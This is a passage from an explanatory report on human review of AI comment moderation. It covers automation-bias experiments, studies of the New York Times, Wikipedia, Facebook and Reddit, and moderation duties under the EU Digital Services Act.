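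Beck and colleagues also required some participants to enter the correct value when they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work made people accept more wrong figures but also reject fewer correct ones. The paper's abstract stresses the first effect, but the requirement did not lower overall accuracy, which was 68% with it and 66% without it. That difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

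A moderation tool creates a similar imbalance if it lets moderators accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason to overrule it. Moderators will probably overrule fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong. A publisher that wants reasons on record could require them for accepting a recommendation as well as for overruling it.

A week before the experiment, the researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI and automation. Participants with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, the result does not show that making moderators more sceptical would improve their work.

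It made little difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect either, perhaps because it was small or people were already doing their best.

Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of their mistakes the suggestions caused. Someone without a suggestion might also have misread a difficult table. To measure automation bias directly, researchers need a group that makes the same decisions without advice.

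### When advice does more harm than good

Whether advice improves accuracy depends on how often it is right and how people respond when it is wrong. If a share $a$ of the advice is correct, correct advice improves accuracy by $g$ percentage points and wrong advice reduces it by $h$ points, the overall change is:

$$\Delta = a g - (1-a)h$$

Suppose moderators decide 80% of cases correctly when working alone, 90% with correct advice, and 50% with wrong advice, so $g$ is 10 and $h$ is 30. The advice then helps overall only if it is right more than 75% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

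A publisher should calculate $a$ from the comments its moderators actually review. If the software publishes and removes the easy comments by itself, moderators will see mostly cases that are difficult for it, and its advice on those may be much less accurate than it is overall. Time pressure can make this worse. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls a person's judgement towards it, becomes stronger when people have less time to decide.

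Advice can also make reviewers' decisions look more reliable than they are. If two moderators work independently and each is right 80% of the time on comments that have a clear answer, they will agree on 68% of them. If both copy software that is right 80% of the time, they will agree on every comment without being any more accurate. Beck and colleagues warn that studies of human review have often measured quality by agreement between reviewers, although the same suggestion may have influenced all of them.

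Shared advice can also make a panel less useful. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers who each had a 10% chance of error reached the wrong majority decision 2.8% of the time. If all three see the same wrong recommendation, and it raises each one's chance of error to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 35% of the time. If a publisher wants several opinions on a difficult comment, at least some of the reviewers should not see the software's advice.

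### Disputes without an agreed answer

Many grey-area comments have no correct decision, so researchers cannot count errors. They can still measure the influence of AI advice by showing reviewers different AI recommendations for the same comment. For example, they could tell half of a group of moderators that the software recommends removing a joke about the mayor, and the other half that it recommends keeping it. If 70% of the first half and 40% of the second removed the joke, the advice would have shifted the removal rate by 30 percentage points.

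*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp. Each of the 50 participants judged which side's account was more reasonable in 70 disputes. Half worked alone, and the others saw a recommendation with reasons, supposedly from an AI system.

The researchers added features to one side's statement that should not decide the dispute, such as a threat or an empty link to an authority. They then compared judgements of the original and altered versions. The table gives the size of the average shift towards the merchant, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium:

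| Feature added to a statement | Without advice | With "AI" advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal to a rule | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Link to an authority | Not significant | 0.31 |
| Threat | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Technical language | 0.24 | Not significant |
| Extra length | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Threats had a smaller effect in the group that saw AI advice, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Participants said the recommendation reminded them to focus on the facts of the dispute. But appeals to a rule had a larger effect when people also saw advice, and empty links became influential. One participant said she trusted citations more "given the verification by AI", although no AI had verified them.

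Li and colleagues conclude that AI advice reduced most of the biases, but the effects of compensation and length were almost the same size in the two groups. The paper also reports the same test statistic, 4.375, for three comparisons, and in two of them it does not match the other figures, so small differences deserve little weight. Some shifts may not be biases, since a merchant who offers a refund has arguably given people a good reason to support him.

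The "AI" advice came from the site's crowd moderators. The researchers selected the moderators' clearest reasons and combined them with the crowd's verdict. This let them control the quality of the advice, but the results do not show how people would respond to a language model's own mistakes. No group saw the same advice labelled as human, so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of receiving advice.

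How the advice presented its reasons may also matter. Criticism of the side it rejected moved participants significantly towards the customer. Reasons for the side it supported had no significant effect, nor did a mixture of the two. Some participants found that criticism exposed flaws in an argument and made them consider the opposite view. A comment moderation tool might give the main reason against its own recommendation, but Li and colleagues did not test that design.

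Their setting resembles grey-area moderation because people had to interpret incomplete and conflicting accounts. But participants chose between two sides, whereas a moderator decides whether one comment can stay. A commenter can still use some of the same tactics, such as citing the site's rules when reporting an opponent.

### Softening hateful comments

Besides recommending decisions, software can change what moderators see to protect them from distressing material. Earlier experiments found that blurring images or showing them in grey could reduce moderators' distress without making their decisions less accurate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach with text in *HateBuffer*.

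Researchers asked 80 people to moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of which contained hate speech, for a fictional news site. The participants were mostly young adults, and only 11 had ever moderated an online community. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20. The control group saw the original comments with targets highlighted and offensive expressions underlined. The second group could not see who the target was. The third saw milder versions of the offensive expressions, written by the language model GPT-4o and selected by the researchers. The fourth saw comments with both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

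| | Original comments | Targets hidden | Wording softened | Both, with originals on request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived severity of hateful comments, from 1 to 5 | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Overall accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Other comments deleted | About 4% | About 4% | About 7% | About 13% |
| Minutes to finish | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

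(The fourth row follows from the accuracy figures and the share of hateful comments deleted.)

The changes made the comments seem less hateful, but all four groups felt worse and more tired afterwards, with no significant differences between them in mood or fatigue. Park and colleagues suggest that participants given softened wording spent longer on the comments and had to work out the original wording, which may have cancelled out any benefit. The session was also short compared with a moderator's working day.

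Participants' accounts were more positive. Three-quarters of those who saw only softened wording agreed that it had protected their well-being. In interviews, some said that hiding the details kept them from absorbing the commenters' prejudices, and others liked being able to prepare themselves before revealing the original. The well-being scales may not have measured these benefits, or participants may have credited the tool with the benefits it was meant to provide.

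The paper reports that HateBuffer did not compromise accuracy and slightly increased the share of hateful comments that people deleted, but neither conclusion is secure. With only 20 people in each group, the true accuracy of the group that could reveal the originals might have been about seven points better or worse than the control group's. The increase in deleted hate speech was not statistically significant. The same group also deleted about three times as many non-hateful comments, so its members may just have become stricter.

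The interviews show how changing the text could cause errors. Hiding the target made it hard to judge a word such as "incompetent", which could be fair criticism of an official or a slur on a group. Some slurs also identify their target, so hiding the target concealed the abuse. Participants who could not reveal the originals said later that they would have deleted some comments they had kept. One person with access to the originals revealed offensive wording only twice, because avoiding it was less stressful.

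These problems would be worse for comments whose acceptability depends on tone. If software softened "our moron of a mayor" to "our mistaken mayor", a moderator would see ordinary criticism and approve an insult that the site might forbid. The joke about the calculator has no offensive expression to soften, and removing its sarcasm would leave the moderator judging a different comment. A publisher could hide the worst language at first but require moderators to read the original before making a final decision, although this would protect them less.

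### Remedies for over-reliance

Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who combined the results of many experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Putting a person in charge of the final decision is therefore not enough to ensure that the combination works well. Researchers have tried several ways of improving it, but only some of them in moderation:

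| Remedy | Tested on moderation? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connect the explanation to words in the post | Yes, with professionals | Faster, with no measured change in accuracy |
| Point out what an earlier decision missed | Partly, on chatbot conversations | More accurate |
| Let people choose where the model may decide | Yes, in a simulated task | Better results than the model alone |
| Pay a bonus for accuracy | No, on emissions figures | No clear effect |
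| Show mistakes at the start | No, on emissions figures | No clear effect |
| Decide before seeing the advice | No, on choices about food | Less over-reliance |

The last remedy, having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice, is the most direct response to anchoring. In *To Trust or to Think*, Bučinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from AI. Designs that made people think before using the advice, including one that required a decision first, reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, but participants liked them less. None of the moderation experiments described above required reviewers to decide first, so it is uncertain how well the method would work in a comment queue.

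Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes longer because the moderator may have to consider a comment twice. A tool could limit the extra work by showing its advice only when it differed from the moderator's decision. If the two matched on 80% of 900 comments, the moderator would have to reconsider 180, which would take half an hour at ten seconds each. But the moderator would then see only advice that contradicted their decisions, which might push uncertain moderators towards the software's answer. Comments that both had misjudged in the same way would also go unflagged.

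Recording moderators' first decisions on grey-area comments also lets the publisher see how often they change their minds and in which direction. If they almost always switch from keeping sarcastic comments to removing them, the software is making the site stricter, even though a person made every final decision.

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai and colleagues (2022) had participants write rules identifying the kinds of comments on which they trusted the model to act, instead of giving them advice on every comment. The model then handled those comments alone, so participants could make one careful decision about a whole group rather than judge each comment quickly. In an experiment with two sets of comments, one of them unlike the model's training data, this approach showed promise in improving on the model's own performance.

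Delegation works best when people can describe the comments they want to hand over. Moderators might let the model remove high-scoring comments that contain a particular slur, but keep discussions of racism for themselves because people often quote slurs there. A rule that finds sarcastic praise for a mayor is much harder to write. Moderators would also need to audit the delegated comments, because they would otherwise no longer see the model's mistakes.

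A publisher can test any of these remedies on its own staff by withholding advice on a random sample of comments. Suppose moderators review 900 comments a day, and the tool records a recommendation for each one but hides it on 10% of them. After 30 days, the publisher can compare 2,700 decisions made without advice with 24,300 made with it. If moderators match the tool's recommendation 70% of the time when it is hidden and 80% when they can see it, the advice has increased agreement by ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. To learn whether the advice also improved the decisions, the publisher would need other moderators to judge a sample of comments from both groups without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

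## Comment sections before and after automation

A publisher can measure a tool's effect by withholding its advice at random, but the main studies of live systems had to use existing records of what sites had done. Some compare a site before and after it adopted the software. Others compare comments that scored just above and just below the threshold at which the software acted.

### The New York Times' histogram

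The New York Times announced in September 2016 that it would develop its Moderator software with Jigsaw, and launched it publicly in June 2017. The software's model learned from the staff's past decisions. For each new comment, it estimates the probability that the staff would reject it and gives a likely reason, such as that the comment is inflammatory. The software shows the comments as dots in a histogram, arranged by probability, and moderators read samples from different parts of it to decide what to publish. Despite the reasons given, some moderators complained to interviewers about high scores they could not explain.

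Sampling saves a lot of time, but a grey-area comment may be published without a moderator reading it. If a moderator reads 20 of the 200 comments in one part of the histogram, finds nothing wrong and publishes all 200, a single sarcastic insult among them has a 90% chance of having gone unread.

### More articles open to comments

Rajadesingan chose 12 months at random from the three years before September 2016 and compared each with the same month four years later, so that both fell at the same point in the presidential election cycle. The comparison excluded the months between September 2016 and July 2017, when the newspaper was testing the system. The data covered about 3.6 million comments and 79,824 articles, 19,090 of which had comment sections.

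About 11% of the articles concerned one of 11 contentious social issues, such as abortion, immigration or gun control. After adjusting for an article's length, its page in the print edition and whether it appeared at a weekend, Rajadesingan estimated how often articles were open to comments:

| Type of article | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About a social issue | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Other | 8.8% | 24.8% |

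The newspaper therefore opened many more articles to comments. Rajadesingan stresses that the increase was smaller for social issues. This is true of the odds, which rose 2.7 times for social issues and 3.4 times for other articles, but in percentage points the increases were almost the same, at 15 and 16. The size of the overall increase is also uncertain, since the standard error implies that the odds for other articles may have risen anywhere from 1.3 to 9 times.

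The newspaper sections that gained the most were Crosswords & Games, Real Estate, Automobiles, Movies and Theater, most of which had seldom allowed comments before. US and world news gained about as much as the average section. Opinion and the Magazine, where comments were already common, gained the least.

Rajadesingan suggests that social issues remain expensive to moderate even with software, because moderators have to check facts and current tools handle subjects such as race badly. That fits what the Vienna moderators said about context. But an editor might also open the crossword to comments because readers enjoy discussing it, and the newspaper was investing heavily in games at the time.

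With the new space, people who commented at least once in a month commented on 17% more articles on average. Most of the increase came from already prolific commenters, who went from 9.3 articles a month to 11.5. People who had commented on no more than two articles in the previous six months fell from 59% of commenters to 52%, while the moderately active grew from 34% to 41%. Some occasional commenters may have become regulars, or some may have stopped coming, and the percentages would look the same in either case.

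### Whether the comments got worse

To compare quality, Rajadesingan took 5,000 published comments from each month and scored them with classifiers that Jigsaw had trained on the newspaper's own moderation decisions. Two people checked eight of the measures on 200 comments. They could not check a ninth, the likelihood of rejection, because only the newspaper's staff know what they would reject.

| Published comments scored as | Before | After |
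| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely to be rejected | 27.3% | 26.9% |
| Attacking the author | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Attacking another commenter | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| Incoherent | 18.7% | 19.9% |
| Inflammatory | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Obscene | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Spam | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Unsubstantial | 26.0% | 27.1% |
| Toxic | 1.9% | 2.9% |

No measure changed by more than 1.2 percentage points, and Rajadesingan concludes that quality stayed about the same. That seems fair for most of the table, but the share of toxic comments grew by half, which is a lot for a newspaper that approves comments before publication. Political language changed between 2013 and 2020, though, so moderators may have been publishing more quotations from politicians, for example, rather than more abuse.

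The classifiers are too inaccurate to settle how much inflammatory commenting changed. They matched the human labels on inflammatory comments only 71% to 73% of the time, and errors like these can make a real change look smaller. For example, if a classifier flags 70% of inflammatory comments and 28% of the others, a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of inflammatory comments will show up as a fall of about four.

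All of the scored comments came from articles on social issues, but the biggest growth in comment sections was in soft news. The results are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the new discussions under crosswords and property stories. Even among articles on social issues, comments in Business Day became worse on almost every measure, while those in World improved.

The largest gap in the evidence is the comments that the newspaper rejected, which outsiders cannot see. Suppose readers submit 1,000 comments, of which 100 are inflammatory, and moderators reject 80 of these. About 2.2% of the published comments will be inflammatory. If 200 of a later 1,000 comments are inflammatory and moderators reject 182 of them, the share will still be about 2.2%, even though readers submitted twice as many inflammatory comments and moderators rejected a larger proportion of them. Wrongful removals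 are even harder to detect from the published share. If the moderators in the first case had also rejected 100 harmless comments by mistake, the share would have risen only to 2.4%.

Other things changed too. The newspaper gained many subscribers, and the later period included fierce disputes about immigration and Supreme Court nominations. The last month listed is April 2020, early in the pandemic. Rajadesingan had no similar newspaper without the software for comparison, and describes the results as correlations.

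At least some direct evidence links the software to the increase in open articles. In 2017, the newspaper announced that it was using Google's technology to sharply increase the number of articles open to comments. No similar evidence links the software to the changes in quality or in who commented.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

When software acts at a fixed score, researchers can avoid many of these problems by using a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a site holds every comment that scores 0.80 or more. Comments that score 0.79 and 0.81 will usually be about equally bad, and they appear in the same week, under the same editors and during the same election, but the site holds only the second. If people whose comments scored just above 0.80 behave differently afterwards from people whose comments scored just below it, the hold is the likely cause.

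The comparison is valid only if people cannot control which side of the line their scores fall on and nothing else changes at the same score. If a site also suspended everyone who scored 0.80 or more, for example, the comparison would mix the effects of the hold and the suspension.

Often the threshold only makes an action more likely, because readers' reports and other systems also play a part. Researchers then use a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of comments affected:

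$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{\text{jump in later violations}}{\text{jump in the share deleted}}$$

Suppose a site deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 60% of those just above it. In the following week, people who wrote the first group of comments break the rules 0.23 times on average, and those who wrote the second group 0.19 times. The difference is −0.04, but the deletion rate differs by only 40 percentage points. The estimated effect of a deletion is therefore −0.04 / 0.40, or 0.1 fewer violations.

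The result applies only to comments that score near the threshold. Whether a comment scores near the threshold also has little to do with whether a moderator would consider it a grey-area case. The joke about the mayor's calculator scored 0.3, so comparing comments that scored around 0.8 cannot show what would happen if the site removed the joke.

### Flags on Wikipedia

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used this method on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A model called ORES estimates the probability that an edit damages an article. Editors who patrol recent changes see a yellow, orange or red mark beside edits that cross the thresholds for "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. A person then decides whether to revert the edit, restoring the earlier text.

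The marks had a large effect on reverts. On English Wikipedia, editors reverted about 6% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold and 17% of those just above it. At the "likely damaging" threshold, they reverted about 25% of edits just below and 47% just above. Edits on either side of a threshold had almost the same risk scores from the model, so patrollers were responding to the mark.

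The researchers wanted to know whether this made treatment fairer. Patrollers tend to distrust edits from people who have not logged in, and they can see whether a registered editor has created a user page, a profile that most committed editors have. Patrollers who rely on these clues may revert a newcomer's harmless edit and miss damage by an established editor.

| Threshold | Editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
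| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maybe damaging | Not registered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Not registered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap between unregistered and registered editors shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6, even though ORES is biased against unregistered editors. A biased model can therefore make a whole system less biased if its users were more biased than the model.

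But among registered editors, the flags widened the gap between those with and without a user page, from 1.6 points to 10.7. TeBlunthuis and colleagues had expected both clues to work the same way. They suggest that patrollers may never have been very suspicious of editors without user pages, or that flags replace some clues and reinforce others. The finding makes it harder to predict what flags will do on a news site, where moderators know regular commenters and some systems automatically hold a newcomer's first comments.

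Treatment of registered and unregistered editors became more even only because reverts rose faster for registered editors. Flagged edits by unregistered editors were also reverted more often than unflagged ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the reverted edits were damaging.

As a partial test, the researchers counted reverts that a third editor later undid. For unregistered editors at the "likely damaging" threshold, this share fell from 3.1% to 2.8%, but the researchers found no such fall for editors without user pages. They take the drop as a sign that flags led to fewer unfair reverts. This is weak evidence because the third editor may have seen the same orange mark and hesitated to undo a revert that it seemed to justify.

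A jump at the threshold also doesn't mean that flags increased the total number of reverts. Patrollers have limited time, and they may have taken some of the time they spent on flagged edits from unflagged ones. The comparison shows how Wikipedia treats flagged and unflagged edits now that flags exist, but not how it would treat either without them. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after the flags were introduced, but reverts fluctuated too much for a clear answer.

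They also question flagging by threshold, because two nearly identical edits receive very different treatment when one scores just above the threshold and the other just below it. Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, instead sorts edits by risk, and patrollers work down the list. A news site could order its comment queue the same way.

(The results for red marks are less reliable, since on some editions bots automatically revert edits above that threshold. The second condition for the method then fails.)

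### Deleted comments on Facebook

On Wikipedia, a person made the final decision. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied what happens when software acts alone. They used 412 million public, English-language Facebook comments that US adults wrote between June and August 2022. Cheng worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and West's laboratory had received gifts from Facebook.

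The software was a classifier for violence and incitement. It hid a comment that scored above one threshold, and readers could see it only by changing a setting to display all comments. It deleted a comment that scored above a higher threshold and sent the commenter a warning. Other systems could delete a comment that scored below the threshold or keep one that scored above it, so the researchers used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

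In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deleting one comment led Facebook to hide or delete about 0.95 fewer later comments. In similar threads just below the deletion threshold, Facebook hid or deleted about 1.5 later comments per thread. The effect was nearly as large when the researchers excluded the deleted comment's author, so other people were also breaking the rules less. They conclude that deletion keeps conversations from derailing.

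However, the threads became much shorter. Deletion led to about 13 fewer later comments in threads that would otherwise have had about 28. If the rate of violations per comment had stayed the same, this drop alone would have prevented about 0.7 interventions, or three-quarters of the reported effect. This calculation is rough because both estimates have wide margins of error. Deletion may have worked mainly by ending arguments early. Facebook may accept that when an argument contains threats, but a newspaper editor who wants readers to debate a bus plan might see it as a loss.

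In longer threads, the researchers detected no effect on either outcome, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out an important one.

They also followed people whose comment the software deleted. In the week after a first deletion, authors just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments or posts and had 0.23 interventions. The table shows how much deletion changed the totals over longer and longer periods, with 95% confidence intervals:

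| Days after the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 14 | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) |
| 21 | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| 28 | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues infer that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but only briefly from commenting. The effect on rule-breaking is well supported, but it is less certain that the effect on commenting was brief, since the data after 28 days are consistent with both a loss of ten comments and a gain of six. Most of the fall in interventions had also happened by the end of the first week. After that, people mainly seem not to have made up for the violations they hadn't committed earlier.

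Facebook's systems determine when an intervention occurs, so the study would count a user as reformed if that user had learned to write threats as jokes that the classifier missed. Commenters can also learn to evade detection from Coral's warning, for example by changing "moron" to "genius".

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour, either in the thread or by the comment's author, but it still spares readers from the comment. Hiding and deletion took place at different scores, and only deletion is known to have come with a warning, which may have mattered more than removing the comment. If so, a site could get much of the benefit of deletion by telling people which rule they broke.

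### What moderators do with the time they save

Publishers often justify automation by saying it frees moderators for more interesting work. He, Hong and Raghu (2024) tested a version of this claim in *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, with data from 156 subreddits. After a subreddit adopted bots, its volunteer moderators did 20.9% more enforcement themselves, mainly of rules that require judgement. In larger communities they also gave more explanations and suggestions, and they were more likely to stay on.

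Bots seem to have taken over enforcing the mechanical rules and left people more time for the rest, which is encouraging for grey-area comments. In *Man or Machine*, Becker (2022) interviewed the researcher He, who had moderated a subreddit about data visualisation while doing the research. The subreddit's first rule was that a chart must be of high quality. The moderators mostly did not use bots to enforce it, because nobody could easily turn "high quality" into an instruction.

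More enforcement is not necessarily better, though. The figures count moderators' actions but don't measure whether their decisions were right. The records in an earlier version of the study came from 2013 and 2014, when Reddit's bots were simple programs that made plenty of mistakes for people to reverse.

The communities also chose when to adopt a bot. A before-and-after comparison can account for changes across Reddit by including communities that had not adopted one, but it cannot easily separate the bot's effect from the effects of whatever led a community to adopt it. A subreddit that attracts thousands of new members may install a bot and ask its moderators to work harder in the same month. Part of the 20.9% could then be due to the newcomers. A threshold comparison would avoid this problem, but no score determined which subreddits adopted bots.

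Another, less encouraging study of Reddit, Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection*, found that bots that enforced rules made human moderators less central to their communities. Where there were fewer such bots, prominent members worked out norms with one another and with everyone else. Both findings could be right, because moderators may remove and explain more while spending less time in the conversations through which a community agrees on its rules. In Ruckenstein and Turunen's terms, the software would have helped with cleaning and some kinds of care but reduced the need for other kinds.

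### The Financial Times' account

In *Keeping the conversation clean*, Financial Times community editor Lucy Warwick-Ching describes the newspaper's first six months with a moderation tool from Utopia Analytics, which also supplied Suomi24. Before that, the newspaper had too few moderators to keep every thread open, so it closed some at weekends. (Weekend articles at the New York Times also had much lower odds of being open to comments.) Hiring more moderators was too expensive, and building its own system would have taken staff away from other projects.

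The newspaper trained the tool on 200,000 of its readers' comments. Moderators then checked every decision by hand, and it took a couple of months to get the decisions right. The article reports several benefits but gives no measurements of them:

| What the newspaper reports | What would test it |
| --- | --- |
| The tool catches most sexist and racist comments | An audit of published comments |
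| No significant complaints about unfair rejections | An audit of rejected comments |
| Readers noticed more civility | Blind ratings of comments from before and after |
| Moderators have more time to find story leads | Records of how they spend their hours |

Warwick-Ching is in a good position to know how her team's work has changed, and she admits that the tool is "not perfect". People at the newspaper could easily check her statement that no moderator lost a job. The claims about accuracy are weaker. Readers who email to praise the comments are the ones who stayed, and a commenter whose polite remark disappears may leave without complaining. The manual checks should have given the newspaper an error rate for each kind of comment, which would have been far more useful to other publishers than the emails.

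Utopia Analytics sponsored the series in which the article appeared, although it had no editorial control.

### Participation, attention and equal treatment

Commenting increased at the New York Times and decreased on Facebook, mostly because the two organisations used their software differently. The New York Times used the time it saved to open more articles to comments. Facebook's software deleted comments in existing threads, and people then wrote less in those threads. Both effects could occur at the same newspaper, which would then have more threads with less argument in each.

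Reddit's bots seem to have shifted moderators' attention towards rules that need judgement, while Wikipedia's flags drew it to whatever the model scored as risky. The queues in most commenting systems are closer to Wikipedia's approach, which helps with grey-area comments only if they score highly.

Only the Wikipedia researchers measured how software changed the treatment of different groups of people. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not compare deletions by dialect, religion or political opinion, and Rajadesingan could not see whose comments the New York Times rejected. This is a serious gap in the evidence on comment sections, given how early classifiers scored African American English. The systems in these studies also predate the language models that publishers are now considering. A model that follows written rules might spread moderators' attention differently, but researchers would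 have to measure its effects on a live comment section separately.

A publisher that holds comments above a fixed score already has most of the data needed to compare commenters just below and just above that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and 40% of 3,000 newcomers whose comments scored just below it commented again within a month, compared with 34% of another 3,000 whose comments scored just above it. Holding comments would then seem to reduce the share of newcomers who return by about six percentage points, with a margin of error of two and a half. The publisher could repeat the calculation for regulars to see whether holding their comments has a smaller effect.

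On a site that uses Coral's warning, the comparison has to use the score of each comment's first draft. Otherwise the group just below the threshold will include people who wrote something harsher and then edited it until it passed.

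## What the law requires of human review

European law allows a site to remove a comment that no person has read. The main duty to involve people applies when the commenter complains about the removal, and it probably does not cover most newspapers' comment sections. Publishers' liability for what readers write gives them a reason to remove doubtful comments.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

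The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to companies that host other people's content for users in the EU. It covers removals under a site's own rules as well as removals of illegal content, so it gives some protection to the author of a legal joke about a mayor. Three of its articles matter most for automated moderation:

- Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. If the site moderates automatically, the report must include indicators of the software's accuracy and its possible rate of error.
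- Article 17 requires the site to give commenters a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes a comment or makes it less visible.
- Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints about their decisions, free of charge, for at least six months. Under its sixth paragraph, platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone.

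Article 15 does not specify how to measure the error rate, but it lets the European Commission set a template for the reports. A random audit would give a more useful figure than a count of successful complaints.

A statement of reasons must name the rule, explain why the comment breaks it and tell the commenter how to challenge the decision. Where applicable, it must also disclose whether software found the comment or helped to decide on it. A notice that says only "Your comment violated our guidelines" would not be enough. The site owes a statement only to people whose electronic contact details it has. The duty arguably also applies when a moderator rejects a comment before publication, since that comment is just as invisible as one removed later, although Article 17 does not mention pre-moderation.

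None of these articles requires a person to approve a removal. Article 16, on reports of illegal content, even allows automated decisions if the site tells the person who made the report that it used automation. Article 14 requires sites to describe their use of algorithms and human review in their terms, and to enforce their rules diligently and with regard for freedom of expression. A site that knew its software misread sarcasm and did nothing about it might struggle to show that it had been diligent, but this does not amount to a duty to have a person read every comment.

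Even Article 20 leaves room for cursory review. Software could draft the decision on a complaint, and an employee could approve it after a glance. The article sets no minimum review time and does not define "appropriately qualified".

### Newspaper comments as an ancillary feature

The duty to handle complaints applies only to "online platforms", meaning services that store users' content and distribute it to the public. Recital 13, one of the introductory passages that guide the Act's interpretation, excludes services for which this is only a minor and purely ancillary feature. Its example is the comment section of an online newspaper, where the main service is clearly news published under the publisher's editorial responsibility.

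A comment section that qualifies for this exclusion still has to follow the rules for hosting services:

| Duty | Social platform | Ancillary comment section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe moderation in the terms (Article 14) | Yes | Yes |
| Report yearly, including error rates (Article 15) | Yes, unless small | Yes, unless small |
| Accept reports of illegal content (Article 16) | Yes | Yes |
| Give reasons for removals (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
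| Handle complaints under qualified staff (Article 20) | Yes, unless small | No |
| Take part in out-of-court settlement (Article 21) | Yes, unless small | No |

Under the recital, a comment section "could" be ancillary, so a newspaper cannot assume that the exclusion applies. There must also be objective technical reasons why people cannot use the feature without the main service. A comment section under an article fits that description well. A newspaper forum where readers start their own threads fits it less well, and a standalone forum such as Suomi24 hardly fits it at all.

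### One joke, two sets of remedies

Suppose a reader in the EU posts the joke about the mayor's calculator both on a large social platform and under the article on the newspaper's own site. Software removes both copies as personal attacks. On the platform, she has several remedies:

1. The platform sends her a statement of reasons, which names the rule against personal attacks and discloses the use of software.
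2. She complains and explains that she was mocking the bus budget. Qualified staff have to supervise the decision, and if her complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must restore the joke without undue delay.
3. If the platform refuses, she can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, for free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. Its decision does not bind the platform.
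4. She can also go to court at any stage.

People who report a comment as illegal also have these rights if the platform keeps it. If a supporter of the mayor had reported the joke and the platform had kept it, the supporter could have complained.

If the newspaper's comment section is ancillary, the newspaper also owes her a statement of reasons but does not have to offer a formal appeal. Article 12 entitles her to a way of contacting the newspaper that does not rely solely on automated tools. She can therefore write to a person, as commenters already do at many publishers, but the newspaper does not have to reconsider its decision. She could in theory sue, though few people would over a joke.

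Both routes are slow compared with how long a comment thread stays active. The New York Times usually closes its threads after a day, so even a quick and successful complaint there might restore the joke only after readers had left. Review after the decision makes more sense for a suspended account, which is still worth having a month later.

### Liability for readers' comments

Publishers also risk being sued over comments they leave up. The leading European case began when Delfi, one of Estonia's largest news portals, published an article about a ferry company. Some of the 185 comments on the article expressed hatred of a person connected with the company or threatened violence. Delfi removed those about six weeks later, when the person's lawyers complained. Estonian courts held Delfi liable and awarded the person the equivalent of €320.

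In 2015, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by 15 votes to 2 that holding Delfi liable for readers' comments had not violated its freedom of expression. Delfi was a commercial publisher that invited comments, earned advertising revenue from the visits they brought and controlled what stayed on the page. It had a button for reporting comments and a filter that deleted those containing certain vulgar words. The filter had missed hatred and threats that, the judges noted, were mostly not hidden in metaphor. The court concluded that states may hold such a publisher liable if it fails to remove clearly unlawful comments without delay, even when nobody has reported them.

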